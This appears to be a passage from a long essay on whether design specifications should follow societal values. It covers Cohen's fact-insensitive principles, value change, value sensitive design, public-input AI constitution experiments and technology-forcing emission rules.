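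These arguments defeat the strong claim that values alone determine the specification, but they weaken the moderate claim that values set the direction much less. Dewey's pork eaters go wrong because they forget that they also value their houses, which they could have known before the first fire. Rittel and Webber's argument applies to the company with the camera chip as much as to the council, since a team that starts from a camera has also settled what the problem is. Swartout and Balzer showed that specifications change during the work, but that doesn't make it pointless to write one first. Berry and Wing (1984) noticed that software teams succeed both when they begin with a specification and when they begin with a rough prototype. They suggested that both methods work because, by the time a team builds the real system, it is thinking carefully about the problem for the second time. If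 so, an early specification can be valuable even when the team later rewrites most of it.

### Principles that don't depend on facts

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Facts and Principles* (2003) that people's most basic principles don't depend on any facts, including facts about what is feasible. A councillor might defend the council's view that help should arrive within an hour by pointing out that people who lie on the floor for longer often suffer lasting injury. But this fact supports the view only for someone who also believes that a town should protect people from avoidable injury. If she defends that belief with another fact, she needs a further principle to explain why the new fact matters. According to Crooked Timber's summary, *Cohen on facts and principles* (2003), Cohen held that this series of justifications soon ends in a principle that is not based on a fact.

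*Explanation and Justification* (Johannsen, 2016) supports the argument with a point about logic from David Miller. A statement of fact never implies by itself what anyone ought to do, so every argument from a fact to a principle needs another principle among its premises. This is hard to deny, and some critics, including Kofman (2012) in *How Insensitive*, have objected that Cohen's thesis is trivial. Miller's point also doesn't show that anyone's basic principles are good. Johannsen repeats Robert Jubb's example of someone who reasons from "everyone who is evil should be killed" and "all people under six feet tall are evil". This reasoning justifies nothing, even though it ultimately rests on a principle that doesn't depend on any fact.

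The thesis implies that if nobody can yet build what a principle calls for, designers have a reason to do something else today, but no reason to give up the principle. After the failure of the Soviet Union, Cohen, himself a socialist, warned other socialists against deciding that what they couldn't have was not worth wanting. People who forget why a goal was good "will not try to bring it within reach", and they may not pursue it when it becomes attainable.

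People are also poor at telling permanent limits from temporary ones. Johannsen's example is natural ability. Political philosophers who care about equality have generally assumed that no government can change how talent is distributed, so they have concentrated on money and other social goods. Some think unequal talent is unfair in itself, and others think it is unfair only when it leads to unequal social goods. This disagreement had little practical importance as long as governments could redistribute only social goods. If genetic technology can ever raise people's abilities, the first group will have a reason to give priority to the least able, while the second may see no need to change anything. They can respond sensibly to the new technology only if they know why they supported redistribution.

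Cohen's basic principles are far too general to build from, however. A designer can't derive the figure of one hour from "protect people from avoidable injury", or 450 square centimetres from "animal welfare". Cohen's argument applies to the very top of the value hierarchy, while Swartout and Balzer were writing about the bottom. One can therefore consistently hold that a community can settle some of its values, but not its specifications, without knowing what is feasible.

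The economist Amartya Sen doubted that an ideal is much help even in choosing between real options. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he pointed out that nobody needs to know that Everest is the highest mountain to compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley. The option most like the ideal is also not always the next best. A person who prefers red wine to white may like either better than a mixture, although the mixture is closer to red than white wine is.

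In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when an economy can't satisfy one of the conditions for the best outcome, satisfying the others may no longer be desirable. The browser cookie project is a similar case in design. Few visitors would read a notice that disclosed everything a website does with their data, so when full comprehension isn't possible, a shorter notice may come closer to informed consent.

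Sen's criticism and the theory of the second best are both objections to treating an ideal specification as a checklist and satisfying as many items as possible. Neither is a reason to discard the ideal. A council that only compares the alarms on sale can find the best of them, but it won't learn what new alarm would be worth inventing.

### An example with privacy and accuracy

Suppose engineers score fall alarms from 0 to 1 on privacy (P) and accuracy (A), and present technology allows only designs for which P² + A² is at most 1. A perfect score on one measure then requires a zero on the other. If the council specifies 0.9 for each, engineers can't build the alarm, because 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62.

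| Design | Privacy | Accuracy | P² + A² | Feasible now (limit 1)? | Feasible if research raises the limit to 1.69? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council's specification | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.62 | No | Yes |
| Full privacy target, as much accuracy as possible | 0.90 | 0.44 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| Even compromise | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| Company's target | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.99 | Yes | Yes |

A council that insisted on its full privacy target would have to accept an accuracy of about 0.44. If accuracy is the share of falls that the alarm detects, the alarm would miss 56 falls in every 100, compared with 29 under the even compromise. The compromise is about 0.19 below each target instead of 0.46 below one. Many people would prefer it, which makes this a small example of the theory of the second best.

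The example also shows why Lindblom distrusted values stated in advance. At the full privacy target, giving up 0.01 of privacy gains about 0.02 of accuracy, but at the even compromise it gains only 0.01. A councillor who says that privacy matters "more than" accuracy hasn't said whether she would accept either exchange, and she can't know which exchanges are possible until an engineer has described the limit. Cohen's position is coherent, because in theory she could rank every combination of privacy and accuracy beforehand, including the impossible ones, and that ranking wouldn't depend on the limit. But hardly anyone has such a ranking in mind, and most people work out what they think when they see the options.

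The council therefore needs to know what is feasible to choose an alarm today. But what to improve depends on what each organisation wants, even though both face the same limit. The council has a reason to raise that limit, because if research brought it to 1.69, engineers could meet the council's specification with a little to spare. The company is content with a privacy score of 0.3, which it can already achieve, so it has no reason to pay for that research and might prefer to make its chip cheaper.

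Real technical limits are reported by people rather than given as equations, and those people may have something to sell. Correa da Silva (2025), in *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a few companies that profit from one family of AI tools have deliberately distorted public beliefs about what AI can do, and that this leads to bad collective decisions. Similarly, a company that sells cameras has an incentive to tell the council that no alarm can work without images. Before the council lowers its privacy target, it should ask someone who doesn't sell cameras.

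What is feasible can also depend on what people value. Brennan and Sayre-McCord accept Cohen's claim about basic principles for the sake of argument, then argue that whether an option is good or bad can affect whether people can achieve it. The rota of neighbours, for example, is feasible only if enough neighbours think it worth getting up at night for, so a planner who ignored values would misjudge what the town can do.

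### A storm barrier and a way out of value conflict

In the winter of 1953, the North Sea broke through the dikes of the south-western Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. The Delta Act of 1958 gave legal force to a programme for closing off the region's estuaries. Engineers planned to shut one of the largest, the Eastern Scheldt, with a solid dam. This would have made the land behind it safe but turned a tidal estuary with mussel beds, oysters and salt marshes into a lake.

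By the early 1970s, fishermen, biologists and local people were campaigning to keep the estuary open. In 1974, when part of the dam was already built, the government decided instead on a barrier with steel gates that stay open in normal weather, so that the tide can flow in and out, and close when a storm surge is coming. Engineers first had to show that they could build the barrier within a cost limit and finish it by 1985. If they couldn't, the government would build the closed dam. Engineers completed the barrier in 1986.

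At first, the government seemed to have to choose between safety and a living estuary, much as the council had to choose between accuracy and privacy, although campaigners also proposed higher dikes around an open estuary. The movable barrier provided most of the safety while keeping most of the estuary alive. Engineers had no such barrier ready in 1958, and they had no reason to develop one while officials considered only safety and cost. People wanted to keep the tidal estuary before they knew how to do so safely, which gave engineers a new problem to solve.

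The lawmakers of 1958 started from a societal value, safety, but wrote a particular means of achieving it into law, which made it harder to change course when people began to care about the estuary. Cascino (2026), in *Designing Futures That Could Not Be Foreseen*, studied the whole Dutch programme and found that people repeatedly knew enough to change its direction long before that knowledge had any effect. He credits the programme's best moments to people's ability to keep a design open while the brief was still taking shape.

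The barrier didn't settle the conflict for good. At the completion ceremony, Queen Beatrix declared, "Zeeland is safe" (Doorn, 2018, *Values in water*). But the barrier weakens the tides, which wears away the estuary's tidal flats, a process the Dutch call "sand hunger". The sea is also rising, and Cascino cites Dutch scenarios of a 44 to 82 centimetre rise by 2100. Higher water would mean closing the gates more often, and each closure stops the tide, so the trade-off between safety and the estuary has returned. Buysschaert (2025), in *Beyond the Barrier*, has studied how many more closures society would tolerate.

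*Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* (2012), by van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel, offers a general account of such cases. People suffer from moral overload when they have more obligations than they can meet at once. TU Delft's *Dilemma of Moral Overload* gives the example of people who want to protect privacy and also prevent terrorism. Philosophers commonly say that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Van den Hoven and his co-authors add a higher-order duty to make it possible to do what ought to be done, and regard it as an important part of an engineer's responsibility. They think innovation can be moral progress because it expands what is feasible. Van den Hoven's Dutch essay *Innovatie als moreel concept* contrasts this view with an older idea of innovation as "harder, faster, more".

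Contact tracing in the Covid-19 pandemic tested this approach. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* describes governments that wanted both to trace every infected person and to respect privacy, and argues that some such dilemmas can be resolved creatively. Van de Poel and Kudina mention one design that a concern for privacy would lead to, an app that uses Bluetooth to detect nearby phones and stores the contacts on each phone instead of in a central database. This design eased the conflict but didn't remove it, because without a central database health officials learned less about how the virus was spreading.

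An invention isn't always the right remedy. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* also attributes some dilemmas to earlier decisions, such as cuts to health budgets. Other people are overloaded only because they lack money. In *What Do We Have to Lose?*, for example, a man called Jaap believes he must fly home to join a protest in the United States but can't afford the ticket. The duty to innovate also competes with other duties. If raising the limit from 1 to 1.69 would cost the town more than paying people to visit older residents every night, the council should probably pay for the visits.

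### Technologies that change people's values

Cohen's reply doesn't fully answer another of the critics' arguments, that even if a community knows what it values today, the technology it builds may change those values. This possibility makes Collingridge's dilemma worse, because people at the start know neither a technology's effects nor the standards by which they will later judge them.

Van de Poel and Kudina build on Dewey to explain how this happens. They treat values as tools for evaluation that people carry over from earlier experience and partly share with the rest of their society. A new technology can create what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which people feel that something is wrong but can't yet say what. People try out their existing values on the situation, and those values may change in the process.

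In van de Poel and Kudina's simplest example of value change, Jane and her brother Bob have four slices of bread for lunch. Jane believes in sharing fairly, but she is much hungrier than Bob, so she concludes that it would be fair for her to take three. If this new interpretation of fairness applies only to this lunch, the change is called *value dynamism*. If many people reach similar conclusions in many situations, so that "fair" comes to mean "according to need", the change is *value adaptation*. In a society that had no idea of fairness, repeated quarrels over food might eventually produce one, which would be *value emergence*.

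Google Glass, spectacles with a camera and an internet connection, mostly led to value dynamism, a change in how people understand a value. When Google introduced it in 2013, the company took privacy seriously and understood it as wearers' control over their own data. But people near the wearer in a restaurant or a locker room couldn't tell whether the spectacles were recording them, and no setting on the wearer's account would help. They began to describe privacy differently, for example as the ordinary courtesy of strangers who don't stare at each other. An engineer could have met every requirement derived from "control over one's data" and still built a product that many people found intrusive.

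The "right to be forgotten" took longer to develop. People lost jobs over old photographs, or couldn't find work because a search for their name brought up a prison sentence served long ago. In 2014, after some twenty years of widespread internet use, people in Europe gained a right to demand the removal of such material. Van de Poel and Kudina class this as value adaptation but admit that the label is debatable, because a British law of 1974 already allowed people not to disclose some old convictions. Their example of value emergence is sustainability. Foresters in Germany used the term in 1713, but it became a widely shared value only in the late twentieth century, after pesticides, nuclear accidents and other damage had weakened people's faith in steady progress. The campaign for the Eastern Scheldt dates from the same period.

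A follower of Cohen could accept all these histories and still deny that any basic principle changed. They could argue that people always thought nobody should have to live under constant observation, and merely applied that principle to a new fact, Google Glass. This argument works well for the right to be forgotten but less well for sustainability. It is hard to refute because one can nearly always find an older, more general principle behind a new value. The dispute makes little difference to an engineer, because on either account a requirement that served privacy well before the product existed may serve it badly afterwards.

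It matters more whether a change in values is an improvement. *Understanding value change* (2022) uses the contraceptive pill's alleged effect on sexual morality to separate two questions. The first is whether and why people's values changed, which researchers can study. The second is whether moral values themselves changed, so that different conduct is now right. Residents who live with a camera for five years may stop objecting to it because they have learned that it is harmless, or because they have lost hope of anything better, as Cohen feared socialists would. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* also warns that technology can polarise a society and leave it with value schemes that are hard to reconcile.

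### What a revisable specification would require

If both requirements and values can change, a specification has to be open to revision, but not so open that people drop every inconvenient requirement. One safeguard is to record the reasons for each requirement and keep what the council wants separate from what it accepts for now. The record for the fall alarm might look like this:

| Entry | The council's record |
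|---|---|
| Value | Privacy at home |
| Norm | Strangers should not be able to watch a resident |
| Long-term goal | The alarm detects 90 per cent of falls, and no image leaves the device |
| Requirement for now | After an alarm, a nurse may see a blurred outline for one minute |
| Reason for the difference | No sensor can yet tell a fall from a nap without an image |
| Reasons to reopen the requirement | A better sensor passes a trial, residents complain of being watched, or two years go by |

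The norm helps later councillors judge a proposed change. If an engineer suggests showing the nurse a full video, the councillors can ask whether it serves the norm better in the circumstances or only makes the engineer's job easier. The long-term goal stays in the record after the council buys something less ambitious, so nobody can mistake the blurred outline for what the council wanted. When a new sensor comes on the market, the council will know which requirement it affects.

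Revision also requires information not included in the specification. The University of Utah's notes advise officials to build in measures of success and dates for review, but a measure chosen at the start can detect only the problems that somebody expected. Cascino distinguishes monitoring that confirms from monitoring that reveals. A monthly count of detected falls would confirm that the alarm works, but it wouldn't reveal that residents have stopped inviting friends home because of the device on the wall. To learn that, somebody has to visit residents, ask open questions, and be able to report the answers to people who can change the contract.

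The product also has to be changeable, as Collingridge advised. But postponing decisions may not keep options open. Officials and engineers whom Cascino interviewed at the Dutch water authority said that each year of delay leaves fewer and more expensive technical options.

Finally, the council has to make it hard for itself to lower a requirement. A supplier who expects the council to give way has little reason to spend money on a better sensor, so the technical limit the council wanted to move would stay where it is. The council might let engineers tighten a requirement on their own authority but require a public vote to relax one.

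## Whose values should the specification state?

The council's record for the fall alarm lists a value, a norm and a long-term goal, but not the people who chose them. The council claims to serve society's values, but members of that society might disagree about the alarm. A resident who has spent a night on her bathroom floor might accept a camera if it brought help in ten minutes. Her neighbour might refuse a camera on any terms, and the people on call might care most about how often the alarm wakes them.

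The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan explains in *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) why somebody has to choose between values. When everyone wants the same thing from a machine, such as a safe landing from an autopilot, one trained operator can supervise it on everyone's behalf. When a system affects a whole society, people also have to agree on how much of one value to give up for another, and on who benefits and who bears the burdens. Software for driverless cars, for example, might protect passengers, who pay for the cars, by putting pedestrians at greater risk. Engineers can estimate both risks, but their estimates don't determine the right balance. Regulators face the same question when they set a speed limit, because any limit that lets people drive also allows some crashes.

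Someone has to decide which values count as "societal," or there must at least be a procedure for settling disagreements. Designers can consult the people a technology affects, ethical theory, values already expressed in law and public life, or citizens who deliberate together.

### The people a technology affects

The best reason for the interviews and surveys in value sensitive design is that stakeholders know things about their own lives that designers cannot work out on their own. An older resident, for example, can explain what it is like to be watched while undressing, or why she takes off her alarm when visitors come.

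In *What Values in Design?* (2011), the philosopher Manders-Huits objects that the method gives designers no way to tell "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes and whims". She imagines an online system that uses a questionnaire to advise patients with aneurysms, weakened blood vessels that may burst. The patients can't see how the system reached its advice or what the alternatives were. Suppose many of them tell researchers that they fear for their autonomy. They may have misunderstood the system, they may mean different things by "autonomy", and they may change their minds after using it. Manders-Huits finds the same difficulty in a real survey by Friedman, Nissenbaum and colleagues, in which 67 per cent of web users expressed fears about security and 49 per cent about privacy. The percentages don't show whether the respondents had the same thing in mind, or whether security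 should take priority.

Manders-Huits warns that even with a perfect survey, designers who take stakeholders' answers as their moral standard risk the naturalistic fallacy, which here means inferring what people ought to value from what they do value. She also asks whether the majority or the designers decide when stakeholders disagree. Researchers still make this criticism, for instance in *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* (2026), a paper on assistive technology for older people.

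A designer can avoid the fallacy by adding a principle. If she believes that people should have a say in what happens in their own homes, then residents' dislike of cameras gives her a reason to leave the camera out. But her justification now depends on the principle, which has limits. Residents might want to record everything their cleaner does, and the cleaner has a claim to privacy too. Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?* recommends examining whether stakeholders' values are morally acceptable, as well as whether people will accept the product. This answers the charge that designers simply follow opinion, but designers still need a standard for judging which values are acceptable.

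Designers might start from a list of morally important values, such as the one Friedman and Peter Kahn drew up. Its twelve entries include privacy, autonomy, trust, environmental sustainability and, less obviously, calmness. In *Values as Lived Experience* (2009), Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche object that a ready-made list gives extra weight to the values on it, so designers may overlook what matters to the people they are designing for. They want designers to study how people express their values locally. After studying older Australians, Oliver Burmeister and colleagues later proposed adding freedom to the list.

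*Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) reports that Friedman and her co-author David Hendry have answered both criticisms. They reply that the list is an incomplete starting point, and that they commit to no single ethical theory because moral discourse is "rife with disagreement". They consider this openness an advantage, since designers can supply a theory that suits their field. Van Wynsberghe, for example, made care ethics the basis of her work on healthcare robots.

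A starting point does little harm if designers later revise it. Cociancig and Heuer reviewed 37 studies that applied value sensitive design to AI and found that researchers who identified values in the conceptual investigation mostly took them from the literature. Some then checked their choice with focus groups, workshops or interviews. Only one of the 37 studies reported repeating any phase of the work, though others may have done so without mentioning it. Still, Le Dantec and his co-authors seem to have been right to worry about where designers begin.

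### What ethical theory can settle

Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, agree with Manders-Huits that designers should adopt an explicit ethical theory. A theory lets designers give reasons for rejecting a value that most stakeholders hold, and lets outsiders check those reasons. Alan Borning and Michael Muller complained in 2012 that researchers often left their own values out of their reports and so claimed more impartiality than they had. Jacobs and Huldtgren hope to correct this habit too.

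Jacobs and Huldtgren consider grand principles, such as the utilitarian principle of utility, too abstract to settle most practical problems. Reasoning from one settled case to the next is too tied to particulars, because it leaves unstated the principle that makes two cases alike. They recommend a "mid-level" ethical theory, a small set of principles for one field, each of which people must follow unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger obligation. The best-known set, by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, requires doctors to respect autonomy, avoid harm, do good and act justly. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant disagree about why autonomy matters, but both can accept the principle, which helps when people from several professions have to agree on a design.

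Suppose a resident with early dementia has fallen twice and refuses any alarm. Respect for autonomy is a reason to leave her alone, and doing good is a reason to install one. Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge the standard criticism that people rank and balance such principles very differently, and that it is unclear how to justify one ranking over another. They also let designers choose the ethical theory and expect them to justify the choice from the ethics literature. But that literature contains respectable defences of many theories, so the company with the camera chip could look for one that favours cameras.

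Later proposals fill in more of the missing theory. In *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* (2020), Jacobs draws on a theory that defines welfare by what people are able to do and be. *Refining Value Sensitive Design* (2020) combines that theory with procedural ethics, which focuses on how people reach a decision. Either proposal might lead to a better-argued specification. But an ethicist who is right about privacy still has no authority to decide for the town, and residents who never accepted her theory can fairly ask why it should bind them.

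### Values already in law and public life

Public institutions do have some of that authority. In *What Do We Want From AI?* (2026), John P. Nelson argues that AI policy should build on what the policy scholar Barry Bozeman calls public values. These are a society's near-consensus on the rights and benefits citizens should have, the obligations they owe one another and the state, and the principles governments should follow. People can find them in constitutions, major laws and court decisions, and in monuments, speeches and songs.

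Bozeman surveyed more than 2,000 US citizens to find out how much they agree on values. More than 90 per cent supported gender equality, equal access to civil rights, free speech, religious freedom, physical liberty, and protection of people's safety. More than 80 per cent supported protecting minority interests, access to health care, economic opportunity, and privacy.

The best argument for starting with these values is that people have already fought over them and compromised, usually over a long time. They also change more slowly than opinions about a new product. A company that wanted to drop privacy from a specification would have to explain why it was abandoning a value that four in five citizens endorse and the law often protects.

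Nelson himself admits the main weakness, which is that agreeing on values doesn't settle specific disputes. Everyone supports fairness in the abstract, he notes, but Americans disagree vehemently about affirmative action and about reparations for the descendants of enslaved people. Widely shared values can also conflict, as when pursuing liberty damages equality, or the reverse. Similarly, overwhelming support for privacy doesn't help the council decide whether a nurse may see a blurred outline for one minute.

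People who share a value sometimes also agree on what it requires in a specific case. Nelson cites the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, in which a deeply divided Congress banned people from sharing explicit images of someone without consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Nelson also points out that shared dismay at snake-oil medicines and polluted air led to regulatory agencies, whose officials can work out the details case by case. But the harm in these examples is plain and few people will defend it in public, whereas a fall alarm brings two respectable values into conflict. Laws also preserve old compromises, such as the European rules that allowed a caged hen 450 square centimetres.

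### Citizens who deliberate

Nelson prefers deliberation, in which citizens study a technology, discuss it with each other and work out their own priorities and reasons. He doesn't think better polling would solve the problem, because a poll records opinions at one moment, and people's opinions about an unfamiliar technology can change quickly as they learn more. Manders-Huits also wants deliberation in place of surveys, because participants can discover that they mean different things by "autonomy". Residents who had handled three alarms and argued about them for a weekend would probably give the council better guidance than if they had only answered a questionnaire.

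Deliberation is slow, so few people can take part, and the organisers decide whom to invite and what to ask. Some participants will still disagree at the end. How much these weaknesses matter depends on the details, and an experiment with an AI model shows many of them.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to write a constitution for training an AI model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults as a representative sample by age, gender, income and region. They couldn't include race because the survey company's tools didn't track it. They also excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, after a pilot without this filter produced poor data.

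Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The process was closer to a survey whose respondents help write the questions than to a citizens' jury.

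The researchers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They classed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of doing so. But a model that can send messages could report a crime, so the researchers decided a question of value on the basis of a temporary technical limit.

To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. They estimated the share of each group that agreed with a statement, then multiplied the two shares to get its score. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and a statement has 95 per cent support in the larger group and 50 per cent in the smaller. Overall support is 80 per cent, but the score is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. A statement with 86 per cent support in both groups scores 0.74. The effective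 cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would be included. The researchers had no principled reason for that cut-off, which resulted from taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.

Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour to encourage than bad behaviour to avoid.

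The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, from people's choices between models | 6 (± 9) | 8 (± 9) |
| Harmlessness, from people's choices between models | 0 (± 9) | 22 (± 9) |
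| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |

The model with the public's constitution showed no measurable loss in knowledge or mathematics. Raters slightly preferred the other model for harmlessness, but the difference was barely statistically significant. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained why scientists know it was real, and the other refused to answer.

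The model with the public's constitution reflected Americans' political opinions less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. If so, the public got the impartiality it had asked for. A specification that states people's values can therefore produce a system that doesn't share their opinions, and it would be a mistake to count this as a failure when testing how closely the system resembles them.

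*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring method reduces this problem, since a large group can't outvote a smaller one that strongly disagrees. However, it protects only groups that the sorting detects, and with two groups a minority of 3 per cent would hardly affect the result. More seriously, Huang and colleagues included each principle independently and left the model to handle conflicts between them, whereas Rahwan thought society had to decide such trade-offs for itself. They also had no direct measure of how faithfully either model followed its constitution.

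OpenAI tried a different method two years later. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed them requests that reasonable people might want answered differently. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. They differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

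The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it may seem. Participants didn't review the Model Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the ranking model interpreted the Spec. Participants also judged answers without weighing wider consequences, so someone might approve of erotica in one conversation without considering children's safety.

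Researchers used AI models to help turn the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It lists legitimacy among its concerns because people may find an automated process hard to interpret. In a follow-up on the criteria participants wrote for good answers, OpenAI notes that nobody else saw or rated them. On Polis, by contrast, a thousand strangers could support one person's idea. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

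### The power of the author

Whoever writes a specification gains power over the people who have to live with it. Once the council's brief had excluded handrails, no supplier could bid to install them. The stakes are higher with AI. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, objects that a few private firms are writing, without input from citizens, rules that will govern American life. Similarly, according to a 2026 analysis in Lawfare, leading AI developers design their systems according to the views of "a handful of employees".

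A company that chooses which capability to build has a similar power and uses it earlier, since the council can buy only alarms that somebody has developed. The company's choice is also harder to challenge. A council has to publish its brief, and residents can object to the wording or vote the councillors out, but the company with the camera chip need never state a purpose that critics could dispute. Customers can refuse its products, which is a real protection that people don't have against a specification with the force of law. That protection doesn't extend to people who are recorded but aren't customers, such as the cleaner.

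The objection from power is therefore a reason to constrain whoever writes the specification, not to prefer capability-first development, which would leave the same choices to builders who don't have to explain them to anyone. Publishing the specification is a first constraint, and the Lawfare analysis suggests that AI constitutions could give outsiders something to contest. But publication is a weak constraint when the writer can change the text at will. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) warns that voluntary principles last "until they become inconvenient". It gives the example of OpenAI, which announced personalised advertisements in January 2026 after insisting for two years that advertising was incompatible with trustworthy AI.

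At the leading AI companies, the same people decide which capabilities to build and write the specification. Anthropic and OpenAI both invited public input on how a model should behave, but not on whether to build it. Anthropic asked participants to suggest rules for a chatbot, so those who would have preferred to spend the money on something else had no way to say so.

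## What happened when goals were set beyond existing technology?

Governments have sometimes set legal standards that existing technology couldn't meet, so that a whole industry had to develop what was missing. Gerard and Lave (2007) call this technology forcing in *Experiments in technology forcing*. A town council has no such power, so if no supplier can meet its brief for a fall alarm, it gets no alarm. American authorities tried technology forcing with car exhaust in 1970 and with electric cars in 1990. In 2005 a charity, One Laptop per Child, set an equally ambitious target for a children's computer, but it had no legal power to make anyone meet it.

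### Cleaner exhaust by 1975

Car exhaust contains carbon monoxide, which is poisonous, and hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides, which form smog in sunlight. Before 1970, American regulators mostly required only what carmakers had already shown they could build, which gave carmakers a reason not to demonstrate cleaner technology. According to a timeline from MIT OpenCourseWare, the carmakers settled a lawsuit that accused them of colluding to keep clean technologies off the market. In 1970, California and the federal government switched from this "technology-following" approach to technology forcing.

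The 1970 Clean Air Act amendments required new cars to emit about 90 per cent less of each pollutant within five or six years. *Innovation and Technology Policy* (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007) gives the limits and describes how Congress later changed them.

| Pollutant | Original limit (grams per mile) | Original deadline | Deadline after 1977 | Limit after 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 | 0.41 |
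| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 | 3.4 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1981 | 1.0 |

Carmakers could use any technology to meet the standards (National Academies, *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions*, 2006), but Equitable Growth (2016) points out that no existing technology was good enough. The Ford executive Lee Iacocca claimed that the standards could stop American car production. A General Motors vice president gave a similar warning, which is included in *Clean Air Act of 1970*, a collection of industry predictions on the Cry Wolf Project's advocacy site.

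Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how Congress allowed the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the standards for one year if carmakers couldn't meet them. To decide whether to suspend them, the agency held hearings and made its own technical assessments between 1972 and 1975, so it didn't have to rely entirely on the companies' account of what was feasible.

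The solution was the catalytic converter, which passes exhaust over metals such as platinum that speed up chemical reactions. In 1975 carmakers introduced a two-way converter, which turned hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide and water. By 1981 they had a three-way converter that also broke down nitrogen oxides. Firms outside the car industry developed much of the core technology. Lead ruins a converter, so the EPA also required drivers of the new cars to use unleaded petrol, which no carmaker could have arranged alone.

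The carmakers' complaints were partly justified. They couldn't meet the original limits on time, and Congress eventually settled for cutting nitrogen oxides by about 75 per cent instead of 90. But production didn't stop, and regulators tightened the limits again in the 1990s and 2000s.

Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, used half a century of emissions tests to estimate how much American standards had reduced pollution from new vehicles. Air pollution per mile from these vehicles has fallen by more than 99 per cent since standards began in the 1960s, and the researchers concluded that the standards caused between 50 and 100 per cent of the fall. They compared pollutants, model years and types of vehicle whose limits differed, and compared California's limits with the federal ones. This is strong evidence that binding limits worked, but it doesn't show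 how much of the success came from setting limits beyond existing technology, because the researchers didn't compare technology-forcing limits with more cautious ones.

A limit on emissions from new cars is also only a proxy for clean air. In the summer of 1977, most American cities still violated the federal air-quality standards. Congress had set its ambitious goal for new cars, which were the easiest to regulate. Jacobsen and colleagues found that vehicles more than 10 to 15 years old, which are largely exempt from the limits, produce most vehicle pollution in any year. Stricter limits on new cars can even make owners keep their old ones longer. The researchers estimate that the standards of the 2000s and 2010s brought benefits worth 10 to 15 times their cost, but that higher registration fees for the dirtiest vehicles would bring a further gain of about $300 billion.

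### Electric cars by 1998

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-pollution regulator, required large carmakers to make zero-emission vehicles 2 per cent of their new sales in the state from 1998, 5 per cent from 2001 and 10 per cent from 2003 (Davis Vanguard, *The Mandate Might Be Cancelled, but Net Zero Lives On*, 2026). The goal was to reduce conventional pollutants, not greenhouse gases (Legal Planet, 2024).

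In theory, carmakers could again choose their own means, but *History Proves the Value of California's ZEV Mandate* (Cogan, 2022) explains that in practice the rule meant battery cars. Engineers already knew how to build one, and General Motors had shown a prototype in January 1990, months before CARB adopted the rule. But engineers couldn't yet build a battery that would give the car a range and a price most drivers would accept.

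Collantes' *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate* reports that CARB reviewed the policy every two years. By March 1996 the board doubted that people would buy expensive cars with a short range, and it was under intense pressure from the car industry. The Los Angeles Times' *1990 Vote Was the Spark That Drove Electric Cars* reports that the board replaced the quotas up to 2002 with voluntary goals. It kept the 10 per cent requirement for 2003. In CARB's *Consumer Driven Electric Vehicle Introduction Adopted by ARB*, the board's chairman presented the decision as a step towards a viable market, but added, "We now need buyers for electric cars."

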